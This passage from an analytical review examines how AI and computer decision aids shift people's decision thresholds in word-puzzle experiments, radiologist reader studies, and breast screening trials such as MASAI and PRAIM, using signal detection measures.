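Benk and Miller tested whether a recommendation changes the threshold even when accuracy stays the same. They recruited 320 people in the UK through an online panel and kept 290. Participants looked at sets of 16 words, some of them deliberately misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The advice came from pre-generated GPT-4 outputs and was right 70% of the time. One group had no aid, and the other four each used a different interface.

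| Interface | Change in c compared with no aid |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. All the groups had strict thresholds, with a c of about 1.16 in the group without an aid. If d′ were 1, a fall in c from 1.16 to 0.82, the largest in the table, would raise the hit rate from 25% to 37% and nearly double the false-positive rate, from 4.8% to 9.3%. People who got a recommendation, either alone or with an explanation, also lowered their thresholds between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, but the group without an aid and the group without recommendations did not.

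Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias" and that exploring evidence without them keeps the threshold stable. The second conclusion is less secure because the estimated change of −0.09 has a standard error of 0.06. The true change could plausibly be as large as −0.2, about the same as with a plain recommendation.

If half of the puzzles contained the theme and both errors were equally bad, the best c was zero, and the recommendations improved people's thresholds by lowering them towards it. The same shift would do harm in a setting where false accusations are much worse than misses.

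Partial deference could also produce shifts as large as those in the table. Suppose a participant with a d′ of 1 and a c of 1.16 never changes her own cut-off but copies the aid on one puzzle in ten. The aid is right 70% of the time whether or not the theme is present. Her overall c falls by 0.17, or by 0.31 if she copies the aid on one puzzle in five.

The experiment tested lay people on word puzzles, with only 20 trials per person. If half of the puzzles in a phase contained the theme, a single answer changed a participant's hit rate for that phase by 20 percentage points. Benk and Miller report that experts were as susceptible as novices, but by expertise they mean knowledge relevant to the puzzles, which has little to do with a radiologist's or a judge's training.

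### The response to each piece of advice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, because people in them gave advice too little weight. In three experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, a total of 113 people, recruited at an Australian university, judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The colours were split 52 to 48. An aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer first. Participants were told in the instructions that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was right.

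The aid helped people get about 90% of trials right, but they would have done better by copying it every time. Treating orange as "yes", their cut-offs averaged −0.54 after the aid said yes and +0.60 after it said no, while the best values were −1.19 and +1.19. In two of the experiments the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, but people did no better with it. A points system in the third experiment made little difference.

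Bartlett and McCarley could not establish that people moved their cut-offs, because the data were fitted equally well by a model in which each person defers to the aid at a fixed rate whenever the aid disagrees with them. That model fitted only if people's rates were spread evenly between never and always deferring. Bartlett and McCarley found it more plausible that nearly everybody had moved their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough.

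A later experiment with 127 people, *Leaving money on the table*, varied the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task. Performance fell furthest short of the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which the advice was most useful. People apparently don't increase their reliance enough as an aid improves.

Recommendations can lower people's thresholds even if people respond too weakly to them, because these findings concern two measures that can change independently. Benk and Miller measured the average threshold across all cases, whatever the aid recommended. Bartlett and McCarley measured the distance between people's threshold after a "yes" recommendation and their threshold after a "no" recommendation.

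Suppose again that someone has a d′ of 1 and an unaided c of 1.16, and that her aid is right 70% of the time. The best distance between her two cut-offs is about 1.7. If she lowers her cut-off to 0.6 after a yes but raises it only to 1.2 after a no, the distance is 0.6, about a third of the best distance, so she makes too little use of the aid. She has also become more lenient, with her overall c falling by 0.3 to 0.86, because she responded much more to a yes than to a no.

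In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, by contrast, the average rates give an overall c within 0.1 of zero both with and without the aid, but the cut-offs after "yes" advice and after "no" advice were more than 1.1 apart.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, found large differences between cases but little overall difference between designs. They had 152 lay participants search mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer, with an aid that gave written messages and was right two-thirds of the time. People answered "cancer" more readily after a message that a cancer was present or likely. The gap in c was wider when the wording was definite and when every image carried a message, including "Cancer Absent". Yet false alarms, the share of images flagged and PPV did not differ significantly between the four designs. The study had no group without an aid, so it could not measure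 how far any design moved the average threshold.

### Marks before or after an unaided search

If advice influences people while they are still looking, withholding it until they have reached a view might help. Kunar tested this with 20 lay participants, who searched 1,000 mammograms under each of two arrangements. She had pasted a cancer into 10% of the images. In one arrangement, a red box marked any suspicious area from the start. In the other, people searched unaided and gave an answer, then saw any box and could change that answer. The boxes missed the cancer or marked the wrong spot in 40% of the images with cancer, and they appeared in 25% of the images without it.

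People missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared immediately and 21% when they searched unaided first. False alarms did not differ significantly. Kunar recommends starting with the unaided search as the default in clinics, but her signal detection results don't fit the false alarm result. She found a lower c after the unaided search and no overall change in d′, which should have meant more false alarms, and she calls the results puzzling.

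Kunar's scoring method may partly explain the advantage of searching first, which came mainly from images in which the box was in the wrong place. Participants answered only "present" or "absent", so anyone who believed a misplaced box got credit for finding a cancer they had not seen. Kunar acknowledges this and suggests that future studies ask participants to click on the cancer's location. When the box was in the right place, participants missed 11% of cancers if they searched first and 6% if they did not. They spent only about half a second on the second look, which is hardly enough time to search the image again.

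In another experiment, Kunar let people choose whether to see the boxes, and they chose to see them for only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the boxes appeared automatically (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Making an aid optional can therefore change the balance between misses and false alarms because people seldom consult it.

### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

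Never showing a reviewer the advice protects her judgement more thoroughly. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied what they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Berger and colleagues compared this with ordinary advice using ten existing datasets of over 41,000 decisions on skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes, rearrest and other subjects.

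The tree was more accurate by 4.45 percentage points on average, mostly because of how it handled disagreements between a person and the AI. When the AI was right and the person's first judgment was wrong, people who saw the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while a second person who had not seen it reached the correct answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person's first judgment was right, advised people kept their answer 80% of the time, while the second person reached the correct answer only 47% of the time. The tree still gained more than it lost because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

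Berger and colleagues built the trees afterwards by recombining answers that people had given without advice, so no participant knew they were breaking a tie. They also compared one advised person with an arrangement that needs a second person in 22–49% of cases, so some of the gain presumably comes from the extra person. They calculated a criterion (c) as well, but for accepting advice rather than for flagging cases.

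The tree also changes the effective threshold, because it amounts to a majority vote among two people and the software. In the earlier screening example, each reader had a d′ of 2 and a cut-off of 0.5. If three such readers made independent errors, the majority would find 77% of cancers with a false-positive rate of 1.3%, compared with 69% and 6.7% for one reader. The effective threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.74. Recalling every woman flagged by either of two readers lowered it from 0.5 to about −0.1, so the effective threshold depends on the voting rule.

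Real errors are not independent, and the results in the ten datasets were less consistent. Compared with advice, the tree found a larger share of the true cases in all ten datasets but correctly cleared a larger share of the other cases in only five, so an institution that adopted the tree for its accuracy could not count on fewer false positives.

### Seven or ten seconds per case

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) put people under time limits in a simulated military task. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

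Cadets took wrong advice from the algorithm less often than the public did. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but their design makes that interpretation doubtful. They chose at random whether each recommendation was right, and half of the possible kinds of advice were wrong. Advice that is right half the time carries no information in a two-way choice, so ignoring it was a sound policy, although the participants couldn't have known that in advance.

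The experiment does not isolate the effect of time. Kahn and colleagues gave participants either 10 or 7 seconds for each case, but the cases with the shorter limit also hid more of the aircraft, and everybody did them last. Any difference between early and late rounds could come from less time, poorer images, fatigue or practice. The main results are not broken down by time limit, and they don't show whether people called more aircraft hostile after advice, which is what a lower threshold would mean here. To measure the effect of time, an experimenter would have to show the same images under randomly assigned limits, with and without advice, and count how often participants called friendly aircraft hostile.

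Two of the other studies offer indirect evidence about time limits. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference in the prevalence effect between tasks with and without time limits, but tasks with short deadlines tend to be simpler in other ways. Benk and Miller's participants took 28.9 seconds per puzzle with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without one. This suggests that recommendations save effort, but because the difference resulted from the interface, it doesn't show what happens when a manager cuts the time for each case.

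### Students, cadets and professionals

Most participants in these experiments faced no extra penalty for overruling the aid. In Bartlett and McCarley's third experiment, participants lost five points for every wrong answer, regardless of the type of error or the aid's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which people follow advice partly to avoid blame, does not apply to such a task. Students' disregard for a good aid is therefore weak evidence that doctors or judges would disregard one, because fear of blame could lead them to rely on it too much.

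Professionals also work with the same aid for months or years and hear about its failures. They see prevalences well below the 10% that Kunar used, and they have other evidence, such as earlier mammograms. Kunar tested lay people because experiments with rare cancers need thousands of images, and radiologists can't spare the time. She argues that experts and novices search in much the same way, and the evidence on prevalence partly supports her. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and novices, and the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues showed the pattern of errors that laboratory studies predict.

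The closest evidence on advice in this section comes from the dermatologists and endoscopists in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Like the lay participants, they tended to stick with their first answer when the AI disagreed. But they were judging test images and video clips, and no patient was waiting for the result.

Recruiting professionals therefore solves only part of the problem. In Evans and colleagues' study, professional radiologists missed the same cancers two and a half times as often in the clinic as in an enriched list of cases. The researchers could make this comparison only because they had planted known cases in ordinary work. A study that uses only an enriched list can show how an aid changes radiologists' decisions on that list, but the thresholds it measures may not be the ones they use on patients.

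## Reader studies with radiologists

Much of the evidence on AI aids in medicine comes from enriched lists. In a reader study, radiologists interpret stored images with and without an aid, often several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The researchers usually know from biopsies and later records who had the disease, so they can count hits and false positives. The radiologists' answers don't affect patients, because other doctors decided these cases long ago.

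### One list, read with and without AI

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used the screening mammograms of 758 Swedish women, half of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Hospital records showed which women the original radiologists had recalled. Three other radiologists then repeated the procedure, with two of them reading each case separately. If either flagged it, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. They read the cases first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a Lunit program that marked suspicious areas, scored each case from 0 to 100 and flagged those scoring 40 or above.

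| | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.22 |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.2 | 0.63 |

I calculated the last two columns from the published counts using the standard formulas. With AI, the radiologists' c rose from −0.22 to 0.20, about halfway to the software's 0.63. The software's figures are for flags and the radiologists' are for recalls after discussion, but comparing flags with flags gives a similar shift (45% of the way). An earlier study had set the software's cut-off to match the average radiologist's false-positive rate in ordinary screening. The software therefore used a threshold set for a population with few cancers on a list where half of the women had cancer.

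The radiologists may not have changed their own threshold. If they had kept it and adopted the software's answer in half of the cases where they disagreed with it, their hit rate would have been 75% and their false-positive rate 18%, close to the actual results. With AI, the radiologists withdrew 168 flags and added six. Of the withdrawn flags, 161 were for cases they had placed in the middle category of a five-point suspicion scale. Both a stricter threshold and a habit of deferring to the software when in doubt would mainly affect such borderline cases, so the individual readings don't show which explanation is correct.

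The radiologists also became better at telling cases apart, with d′ rising from 1.3 to 1.8, but they still did worse than the software alone. Laboratory studies have similarly found that people improve with a good aid but would improve more by copying it.

The change can look harmful or beneficial depending on whether one judges it by the women on the list, half of whom had cancer, or by the women who come for screening, far fewer of whom do. On the list, the radiologists found 23 fewer cancers and recalled 71 fewer women without cancer, or about three for each cancer lost. Few people would accept that exchange for real patients. If the same changes in the two rates occurred among 10,000 women of whom 60 had cancer, the screening programme would lose about four cancers and avoid some 1,860 false recalls, or roughly 510 for each cancer lost.

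### What else changed between the clinic and the study

The drop in c from 0.93 to −0.22 before any AI was involved fits the prevalence effect. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers the list contained and subconsciously flagged cases more readily. However, a lower threshold can't be the whole explanation. A threshold change that raised the hit rate from 61% to 81% would have raised the false-positive rate to about 6%, not 33%. It could account for both figures only if the spread in how suspicious the images looked were nearly three times as wide for women with cancer as for women without it.

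Missing information probably explains part of the difference. The study radiologists lacked the biopsy histories and reported symptoms that the original radiologists knew, and they had no earlier mammograms for comparison. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, previous studies mostly found that earlier images reduce false positives without changing the hit rate. Removing these images would therefore lower both d′ and c, even if the radiologists' standards stayed the same.

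The results of the discussions support the same conclusion. In original screening, radiologists dismissed 20 flagged women after discussion, 11 of whom were free of cancer. In the study without AI, they dismissed 13, of whom 11 had cancer. Discussing a case presumably helps less when radiologists can't consult an earlier image or the patient's history.

The comparison also favours the original radiologists because their recalls led to the tests that established who had cancer. If a study radiologist spotted a slow-growing tumour that the original radiologists had missed and that nobody diagnosed within two years, the finding counted as a false positive.

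The comparison between the two study sessions is cleaner because the same radiologists read the same images, but they always read without AI first, and that experience could have affected the second session. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists who had completed a training set with immediate feedback found more cancers in the next set but also raised more false positives. The radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study raised fewer false positives in the second session, so a similar order effect would have made the AI's influence look smaller than it was. But the training study used different image sets and gave radiologists feedback, so it is weak evidence of what practice alone would have done here.

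Order also matters for reading time, which fell from 21 to 13 seconds per case. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021) randomised whether each of 18 radiologists saw a case first with or without AI. Reading time for their three-dimensional mammograms fell by less, from 41 to 36 seconds. The largest savings, about 30%, were on cases with the software's lowest score. The hit rate rose from 74.6% to 79.2% with no significant change in false positives. Radiologists can evidently save time with an aid without becoming stricter.

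### How far radiologists move towards an aid

If radiologists drift towards an aid's threshold, a lenient aid should make them more lenient. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists with two to five years of mammography experience software that was more lenient than they were. The software alone had a hit rate of 80.6% and a false-positive rate of 24.6%. Each radiologist recorded an answer, saw the software's output and could then revise the answer. The radiologists' hit rate rose from 54.8% to 59.0%, and their false-positive rate rose from 16.4% to 17.6%.

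A more direct test is to change only the aid's cut-off. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026) did this with chest X-rays from 375 patients. Six radiologists looked for abnormal shadows in the lungs, first unaided and then with the software at a lenient or a strict setting. A month later they repeated this with the other setting.

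With the aid, the radiologists' false-positive rate was 47.7% under the lenient setting and 42.7% under the strict one. The same radiologists' unaided rates in those sessions were 45.2% and 40.9%, so most of the gap existed before they saw the aid's output. Tomiyama and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the strict setting improved results.

The table converts the three studies' results to c.

| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of the distance covered |
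|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | −0.22 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 50% |
| Ahmadinejad and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.35 | −0.09 | 15% |
| Tomiyama and colleagues, lenient aid | −0.55 | −0.67 | −1.09 | 24% |
| Tomiyama and colleagues, strict aid | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.67 | 55% |

The radiologists' thresholds moved towards the aid's in every comparison, but the share of the gap they closed varied widely. The two settings of the chest software were 0.42 apart, yet the radiologists' thresholds fell by almost the same amount with each (0.13 and 0.11). The radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study saw the AI's output while reading, whereas the others saw it only after giving an answer, which may explain some of the variation. Nobody can yet predict from an aid's cut-off how far its users' thresholds will shift.

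False positives can also increase because readers discriminate less well between cases, even if their threshold doesn't drop. In a study by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed marks made by either the AI or a colleague. The final false-positive rate was 20.5% when the AI went first and 16.4% when a colleague did, and the hit rates were 85.2% and 90.7%. On the standard formulas, the threshold (c) was almost the same in both arrangements and slightly stricter with the AI. The extra false positives came from worse discrimination, with a d′ of 1.9 with the AI first and 2.3 with a colleague first.

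### Upgrades and downgrades

Opposite shifts in individual cases can cancel out in an average threshold. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) tracked such shifts in ten radiology residents. BI-RADS is the standard scale for reporting breast images, and grades 4 and 5 indicate enough suspicion to consider a biopsy. The residents graded 223 breasts, then regraded them four weeks later with the AI output and their own first answers in front of them.

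The radiologists changed 216 of 2,230 grades, 125 upwards and 91 downwards. When the AI reported nothing, they made 67 downgrades and 12 upgrades. When it reported high suspicion, they made 63 upgrades and three downgrades. The share of breasts graded 4 or higher rose only from 15.1% to 16.4%, a change that could be due to chance. A hospital that monitored only this share would have missed most of the AI's apparent influence.

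The residents found 82.3% of the breasts that two experts graded 4 or higher, up from 72.0%, while their false-positive rate stayed at about 6%. The distance from the peak for healthy breasts to the cut-off, which determines the false-positive rate, did not change. However, c fell from 0.48 to 0.31, which looks like a lower threshold, because d′ rose from 2.1 to 2.5 and moved the midpoint from which c is measured. An auditor mainly concerned about false positives should therefore look at the distance from the healthy peak to the cut-off as well as at c.

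Cîrlig and colleagues used expert opinion as their standard, so the results don't show whether the residents found more cancers. They also had no group that reread the images without AI, and some grades would have changed on any second reading. The residents gave "trust in AI over initial judgment" as the reason for about a third of the changed grades. They changed roughly a quarter of the grades they had little confidence in and under 4% of those they had been surest of. An aid probably influences thresholds mainly in doubtful cases.

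### When the suggestion is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. They gave 27 radiologists a suggested BI-RADS grade for each of 50 mammograms. The researchers chose the grades themselves but told the radiologists that they came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

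These are among the largest effects of advice in any reader study, but they don't amount to a threshold shift. Wrong suggestions pull grades up when they are too high and down when they are too low, so the average threshold may not change. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made unaided.

In one result that bears on false positives, inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high more often than their senior colleagues did. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change. An aid that raises many false alarms might therefore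 lower thresholds mainly among junior staff.

Having radiologists commit to an answer before they see the AI's may not stop them from following its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI system's grades by one category. Six radiologists followed the wrong grade in 36% of cases when they saw it before deciding and in 34% when they saw it after an initial decision.

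Simple deference can't always explain how experienced screeners respond to decision support. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the UK's screening programme to interpret 60 mammograms, first unaided and six weeks later with Lunit's software. The cases included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 false alarms it had raised on healthy women. On the missed cancers, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% to 39%. On the false alarms, their false-positive rate also fell, from 79% to 61%, although simply following the software would have raised it.

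A higher threshold would explain both changes, and the way the software displayed its output may explain the higher threshold. The software marked any area with a score of 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces an example from the study in which the software put three marks on a healthy woman's images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. A radiologist who was already worried about a shadow may find a score of 35 reassuring. So an analyst can't assume that a mark makes radiologists more likely to recall a patient.

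The researchers advise vendors to minimise missed cancers because readers may dismiss false alarms. But readers using the AI still recalled 61% of the healthy women it had wrongly marked. The study did not test a more lenient cut-off, which could produce many more such cases.

### Is uniformity a benefit?

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects. In one, radiologists make more errors of any kind because they accept bad suggestions. In the other, every radiologist shifts towards the same threshold. The researchers think this second effect could be useful, because a woman's chance of a recall would depend less on who reads her mammogram.

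The argument has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose two radiologists each have a d′ of 2, but one uses a threshold of 0.1 and the other 0.9. A healthy woman has a 13.6% chance of being falsely recalled by the first and a 2.9% chance with the second. If they share 10,000 women equally, 100 of whom have cancer, they will on average find 68 cancers and falsely recall 814 healthy women. If both used a threshold of 0.5, they would find 69 cancers and falsely recall 661, as in the earlier screening example. Differences of this size occur among real radiologists, at least on test lists. Two of the five first readers in Sossavi and colleagues' study had false-positive rates of 3.2% and 9.2%, which correspond to thresholds of about 0.48 and 0.05.

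The benefit depends on where the common threshold lies. In this example, if both radiologists moved to 0.1, they would treat all women equally but produce about 1,340 false positives. Differences between individual radiologists' thresholds partly cancel out across a programme, but an error in a shared threshold affects everyone in the same direction. The threshold in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study reproduced the average habits of screening radiologists. That may be a sensible starting point, but averaging unstated thresholds does not determine how many false recalls a programme should accept for each extra cancer detected.

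Uniformity also has a drawback where two people read every mammogram, because the second radiologist sometimes sees what the first missed. If the same software leads both to dismiss the same tumour, the second reading adds little. A programme could instead bring radiologists' thresholds closer together by giving them feedback on their own recall rates, which would keep their readings independent. None of these studies compared such feedback with decision support.

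These studies also don't establish that aids make radiologists' thresholds more alike. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had only three readers. Some of the residents in Cîrlig and colleagues' study mostly upgraded with AI, while others mostly downgraded. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane describes a study from July 2026 in which AI brought the cancer detection rate of general radiologists closer to that of breast specialists. That uniformity is welcome, but a higher detection rate can come from better discrimination or from a lower threshold.

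### From the list to the clinic

An aid's effect depends on the threshold that people use without it, and an enriched list changes that threshold. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the software had a stricter threshold than the radiologists did on the list, so it reduced their false positives. In the original screening, the radiologists' c after discussion was 0.93, stricter than the software's 0.63. If they had moved halfway to the software's threshold with the same discriminability, their false-positive rate would have risen from 1.6% to 2.3%. Their c before discussion was 0.68, and from that starting point the software would hardly have changed their threshold. The same software with the same cut-off could therefore more than halve false positives in a reader study but leave them almost unchanged or increase them in the clinic.

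Statistical reweighting doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects the mix of cases but assumes that radiologists would flag as readily in a clinic as they did on a list with many cancers. Sossavi and colleagues projected their results to a population in which 0.6% of women have cancer and got recall rates of 20.8% with the AI first and 16.8% with a person first. The original radiologists in the Swedish study recalled about 2% of healthy women.

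Studies disagree about whether radiologists perform better in the laboratory or in the clinic. Evans and colleagues' radiologists found more cancers in the laboratory. In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had earlier read in the clinic, and their clinical readings were better. They also differed less from one another in the clinic, so reader studies may exaggerate how much variation an aid could remove.

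The studies of wrong suggestions are also limited because the aid was wrong far more often than a commercial product should be. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and the software had got almost half of the cases that Taib and colleagues chose wrong. Radiologists who see an error once a month could be less alert to it than these readers were. As in the laboratory experiments, readers faced no penalty for overruling the aid and being wrong, so the results leave out any effect of blame.

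## Trials and working breast screening programmes

In a working screening programme, cancers occur at their natural frequency and women whose mammograms are flagged go for more tests. The programme's records therefore reflect the thresholds that radiologists use on patients, which results from a test set with extra cancer cases may not. However, researchers learn about missed cancers only when they are diagnosed later, and for some studies that information still isn't available.

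### Computer-aided detection in the 2000s

US regulators approved the first software for marking mammograms in 1998. It put up to four marks on the average screening mammogram, and for every mark on a cancer, radiologists saw nearly 2,000 marks on something else. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of the 43 facilities in a three-state study started using it. The table shows their results before and after they adopted it, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

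| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| False-positive rate | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| PPV | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| d′ | 2.15 | 2.13 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.07 |

False positives rose by almost a third while d′ hardly changed, which is what a lower threshold would produce. The researchers concluded instead that the software made radiologists less accurate. When they compared all 43 facilities and adjusted for differences in patients and staff, the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

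The data can't show which is right because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms at the seven facilities after the change. The true hit rate could have been anywhere from 77% to 89%, which corresponds to a d′ between 1.9 and 2.4. The rise in false positives is much more certain because it is based on about 31,000 mammograms. Early difficulties with the change don't explain the rise, since leaving out the first three months at each facility made no real difference.

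Later studies found that the software had a much smaller effect on false positives than first measured. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 US centres between 1998 and 2006. At the centres that adopted the software, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, so the false-positive rate rose by half a percentage point instead of three. The hit rate did not change. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites false-positive rates for 2003 to 2009 of 8.4% with the software and 8.6% without it. The effect may have shrunk because radiologists learned to ignore the marks or vendors improved the software, or the first seven facilities may have been unusual.

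### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on modern AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

In the AI group, the program Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its vendor had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid these marks until the radiologist switched them on, which radiologists were instructed to do at the end of the reading.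 The software labelled roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In both groups, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
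| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| PPV | 30.5% | 25.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives. The margin of error ranges from 9% fewer false positives to 11% more.

Two years of follow-up then allowed the researchers to count the cancers that screening had missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a hit rate of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.5%. By the standard formulas, d′ rose from 2.81 to 3.03 and c fell from 0.77 to 0.66. The cut-off was 2.17 standard deviations above the peak of the healthy women's distribution in both groups, so, as with the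 residents in the earlier reader study, the fall in c doesn't mean that healthy women faced a lower threshold.

A programme can therefore cut its readings by nearly half without recalling more healthy women overall. This result comes from one AI system in one region of a country with a low recall rate. Among women aged 60 and over, the false-positive rate was higher with AI.

### What may have held the threshold in place

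Several features of MASAI could have kept false positives down. The first is that Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias". They wanted radiologists who knew that cancer was rare among low scores and more common among high ones to recall fewer healthy women in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second. This applies the contingent criterion model. Most women have low scores and face the stricter cut-off, so the overall false-positive rate need not rise.

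The delayed marks may also have helped, since a radiologist had looked at the whole image before seeing them. Radiologists also dismissed many of the software's warnings, recalling only 39% of the women it labelled extra-high risk, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false positives.

The number of readers also affects the threshold, though less visibly. More than nine in ten women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. In the earlier worked example, adding a second reader lowered the effective threshold, so removing one raises it. Each remaining reader could therefore recall women more readily without changing the programme's total number of recalls.

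There is a hint that this happened. Radiologists held 3.3 consensus meetings per 100 readings with AI and 1.8 without it. These figures overstate the difference in how often each reader flagged women, because two readers who flag the same woman produce only one meeting. If the two readers in the control group nearly always agreed about whom to refer, each reader would have flagged women at about the same rate in both groups. Records of what each radiologist flagged before any meeting would show whether individual thresholds moved.

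Outside norms may also have mattered. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* gives 5% as the recommended ceiling for recall in Sweden and the rest of Europe. Both groups in MASAI had recall rates of about 2%, so the ceiling didn't constrain them, but the radiologists worked in a system that monitors recall rates. Most were also very experienced, with 11 of the 16 reading more than 5,000 examinations a year.

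The trial varied none of these features separately, so a programme that copied the triage but showed the marks immediately couldn't count on the same result. The trial also has two limits as evidence about thresholds. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group they would read for. If months of working with AI had changed their habits in general, the change would have carried over into the control group and the comparison would not have detected it. MASAI also raised throughput by cutting the number of readings per woman, not by asking radiologists to read faster, so it provides no evidence about the effects of time pressure. Nor did it test using the saved hours to screen more women with fewer staff.

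### A "normal" tag and a safety net

Germany's PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI but was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for about 462,000 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists read every examination. The AI came from Vara, a company whose staff were among the researchers.

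The software had two features that should push recall in opposite directions. It tagged the 57% of examinations that looked least suspicious as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing unless the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. A "safety net" alert then showed her the location of the suspicious area, and she had to confirm or change her answer. The remaining examinations got neither a tag nor an alert.

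The safety net could only add flags. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their answer after 1,077 of them. Consensus conferences then recalled 541 of these women, of whom 204 had cancer, so there were fewer than two false recalls for each cancer found.

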